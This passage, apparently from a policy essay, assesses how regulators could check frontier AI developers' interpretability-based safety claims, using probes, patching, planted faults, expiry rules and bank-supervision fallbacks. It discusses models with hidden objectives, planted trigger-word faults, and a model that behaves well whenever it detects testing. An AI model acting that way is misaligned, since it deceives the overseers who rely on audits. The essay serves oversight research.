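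This partly repeats the mistake people made with SHAP. Vadrevu treated properties SHAP happens to have as the ones an auditor needs, and here a score one probe happened to reach is treated as the one safety requires. But the floor can at least rule out a bad probe, and the pilot is voluntary.

A better floor would start from the decision the probe informs. If the model receives 100,000 requests a day, nearly all harmless, and reviewers can read 1,000 alarms a day, the probe can flag about 1% of harmless requests. The overseer would then decide what share of bioweapons requests the probe must catch at that false-positive rate, given the other safeguards.

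The minimum standard for the comparison before and after training is very low. If safety training made no real difference, random measurement error would still produce a positive result about half the time.

The three lines of evidence are also probably not independent. Suppose each would pass for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the overseer starts out 50% confident. Three independent passes would raise that confidence to 99%. If the three lines always passed or failed together, three passes would raise it only to 82%, the same as a single pass.

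The real figure is probably in between. The patching experiment adds some evidence beyond the probe, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. But all three lines of evidence come from the same model, and the developer may use the same prompts for all of them. If most of the dangerous prompts contain the word "virus", the probe can learn to recognise the word and the patching can find the components that respond to it. Safety training on similar prompts may have strengthened both.

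The verifier's own examples would expose some errors of this kind. Repeating the analysis would expose fewer, because the verifier follows the developer's published code. Repetition can catch a false report, but a mistake in the code would produce the same wrong answer again.

Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply that no single line of evidence is decisive and that agreement among three is worth more than any one alone. That is true, but the verifier could also make the lines more independent by writing a separate set of prompts for each and analysing at least one with its own code.

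The pilot also can't yet run on the models that prompted it. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in an enclave for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they describe full patching on models with 405 billion or more as aspirational. Comparing a model before and after training requires its original weights, which developers may be reluctant to share.

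It is also much easier to check that a model refuses bioweapons requests than that it has no hidden objective. The pilot sensibly excludes claims that a verifier can't settle with examples, so even a perfect pilot would leave the hardest absence claims unsupported. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if internal evidence can't become reproducible enough, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

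### Rules that can outlast a tool

A rule can reduce the risk of lock-in by specifying the claim developers must support and letting them choose the method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise say that guidance on banks' models needn't be specific to a technology but does need regular updating. But the American guidance on bank models was already neutral about methods, and it left open how to test an explanation's accuracy. A rule for frontier AI should therefore also set a maximum error rate for the evidence and specify the kind of test used to measure it. A developer could then replace a probe with a better method without waiting for a change in the law.

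The SHAP precedent supports this safeguard only indirectly, because SHAP became customary under rules that didn't require it. A test can also become locked in. If a regulator required a certain score on AuditBench, developers could train their tools on its public models until the score was weak evidence of how well the tools work. To prevent this, an outside body would have to keep some planted faults secret and replace them regularly.

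Expiry dates would force someone to re-examine the evidence. A fixed date is easy to administer, but a model update is a better trigger because, as Shire and Kim found, it can sharply raise a probe's false-positive rate. A third trigger would be the failure of an assumption behind the evidence. Any of these should make the claim lapse until the developer retests it, because renewing a certificate automatically would make it another formality. The developer would bear most of the cost, and an overseer would need to allow time for the retest so that a routine update didn't shut down a service.

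Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform that could help detect when an assumption has failed. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results there, and record which assumptions and experiments each claim relies on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. If a system card had cited a high label score as proof that an SAE feature was meaningful, the developer and its overseers would have received a warning when Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can score about as well.

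The platform would also host guidelines that anyone could challenge and revise. Lan and colleagues compare these with standards in other fields, such as the minimum reporting requirements for certain genetics experiments. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say nobody should trust the audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. The proposal depends on volunteers and has no users yet.

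Guidelines that can change at any time would also be awkward to enforce, because a developer needs to know which version applied on the day it released a model. A regulator could solve this by adopting a dated version once a year.

Outside reviewers have less reason than the developer to accept a flattering result, but they often can't run the tools. *The Mask Is Not the Model* found that some models wouldn't load on ordinary hardware. It therefore argues that the organisation releasing a model should issue the certificate, which would leave the judgement with the party that most wants the model to pass.

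One way around this is for outsiders to keep the answers secret while the developer runs the tools. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and Kane and colleagues suggest adapting such services for audits. An outside body could use one to plant faults in some copies of a frontier model and train others on harmless data. The developer's team would then have to identify the faulty copies, and the outside body would publish the numbers of misses and false alarms. This would measure the error rates of a private tool on a private model. However, work by Szablewski and colleagues suggests that faults planted by brief fine-tuning may be unrealistically easy to find.

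### Fallbacks from bank supervision

These safeguards are all meant to improve the evidence, but an overseer also needs to know what to do when the evidence stays poor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest several measures for banks whose models nobody can fully explain. Some of these measures would suit frontier AI better than others.

One proposed safeguard is a set of tiers, with stricter standards of explanation for riskier uses. A bank can assign these tiers by use because it knows whether a model will choose advertisements or set its capital. But the same frontier model can write poems and attack computer networks, so an overseer would have to base the tiers on what the model can do and who can use it. Anthropic's separate versions for vetted users and the public already work a little like this.

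Waivers of explainability requirements transfer poorly from banking to frontier AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let a bank use a complex model that falls short of the standard for explanations, provided that it performs much better than simpler ones. For a credit model, better performance mostly means fewer bad loans. A frontier model that performs better may also be better at hacking, which makes it more worrying if it is unexplained. They would also limit waivers to models that fall only somewhat short of the standard, and frontier models fall far short for the claims that matter most.

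They also want frequent tests, some run by third parties, of whether a model's outputs stay consistent under different conditions. A frontier developer can run such tests and also check whether its interpretability tools give consistent readings. But a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave consistently in every test and differently elsewhere.

The most useful measure may be readiness to stop using a model quickly, with automatic circuit breakers for extreme situations. Anthropic switches risky requests to an older model, which shows that a developer can do this for part of a model's work. It is difficult to know when to act. A bank would stop using a model when it noticed a flaw in performance, but a hidden objective might not cause a noticeable flaw until it caused serious harm. A developer also can't recall a model whose weights it has published.

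Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' proposal for capital rules suggests a better arrangement. They would let banks use complex models to calculate how much capital they need, but set a stricter minimum that applies whatever the model calculates. A frontier overseer could likewise require certain restrictions and monitoring for every highly capable model, even if evidence from its internals showed no problems. This would limit the damage if that evidence was misleading, though it would also burden models that were safe.

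### What to do first

Measures with good evidence and low costs are listed first. The costs are rough judgements because hardly anyone has published figures for them.

| Rank | Safeguard | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baselines, shuffled evidence and positive controls | Strong: they have repeatedly exposed misleading results | Low |
| 2 | A claim and a failing result fixed in advance, with publication either way | Moderate: SHAP shows the harm of having no failing result, but nobody has tested the remedy in a regulated firm | Low |
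| 3 | Credit for clean audits only in line with a measured detection rate | Strong: it follows from the arithmetic | Low, once someone has measured the rate |
| 4 | Planted faults, with healthy models for comparison | Strong for exposing weak tools, uncertain for predicting success on natural faults | High |
| 5 | Retests after model updates, and expiry dates | Moderate: direct evidence for probes, little for other methods | Moderate |
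| 6 | Minimum restrictions and readiness to stop | Moderate: they don't depend on the internal evidence being right | High for useful models |
| 7 | Rules that name the claim and error rate, not the tool | Indirect: no major rule required SHAP | Low |
| 8 | Review by outsiders | Plausible, with little direct evidence | High, mainly because of access |
| 9 | The pilot with three lines of evidence | Untested | High, and not yet feasible for the largest models |
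| 10 | A platform for continuous review | Untested | Uncertain, since it relies on volunteers |

Planted faults rank fourth because a good set takes a lot of work and a bad set can mislead. A developer can add baselines and a failing result to its next system card, whereas a convincing detection rate might take dozens or hundreds of test models. Planted faults would rank first if effort didn't matter, because without them nobody can tell how much confidence a clean audit justifies.

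Outside review might deserve to rank higher, because the internal safeguards all rely on the developer to report honestly. A developer under pressure to release a model could choose an easy baseline or define failure as a result it knows won't occur. If outsiders could plant the faults through a fine-tuning service, their review would be cheaper and would move up to tie with planted faults for fourth.

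The pilot is the most carefully specified proposal, but it ranks low because it still needs a better floor and a trial on a smaller model. Researchers could run that trial now on an open model with 7 billion parameters, because it would require no confidential information from developers. They could include a model trained to refuse only when it sees certain words, and test whether it would pass on all three lines of evidence.
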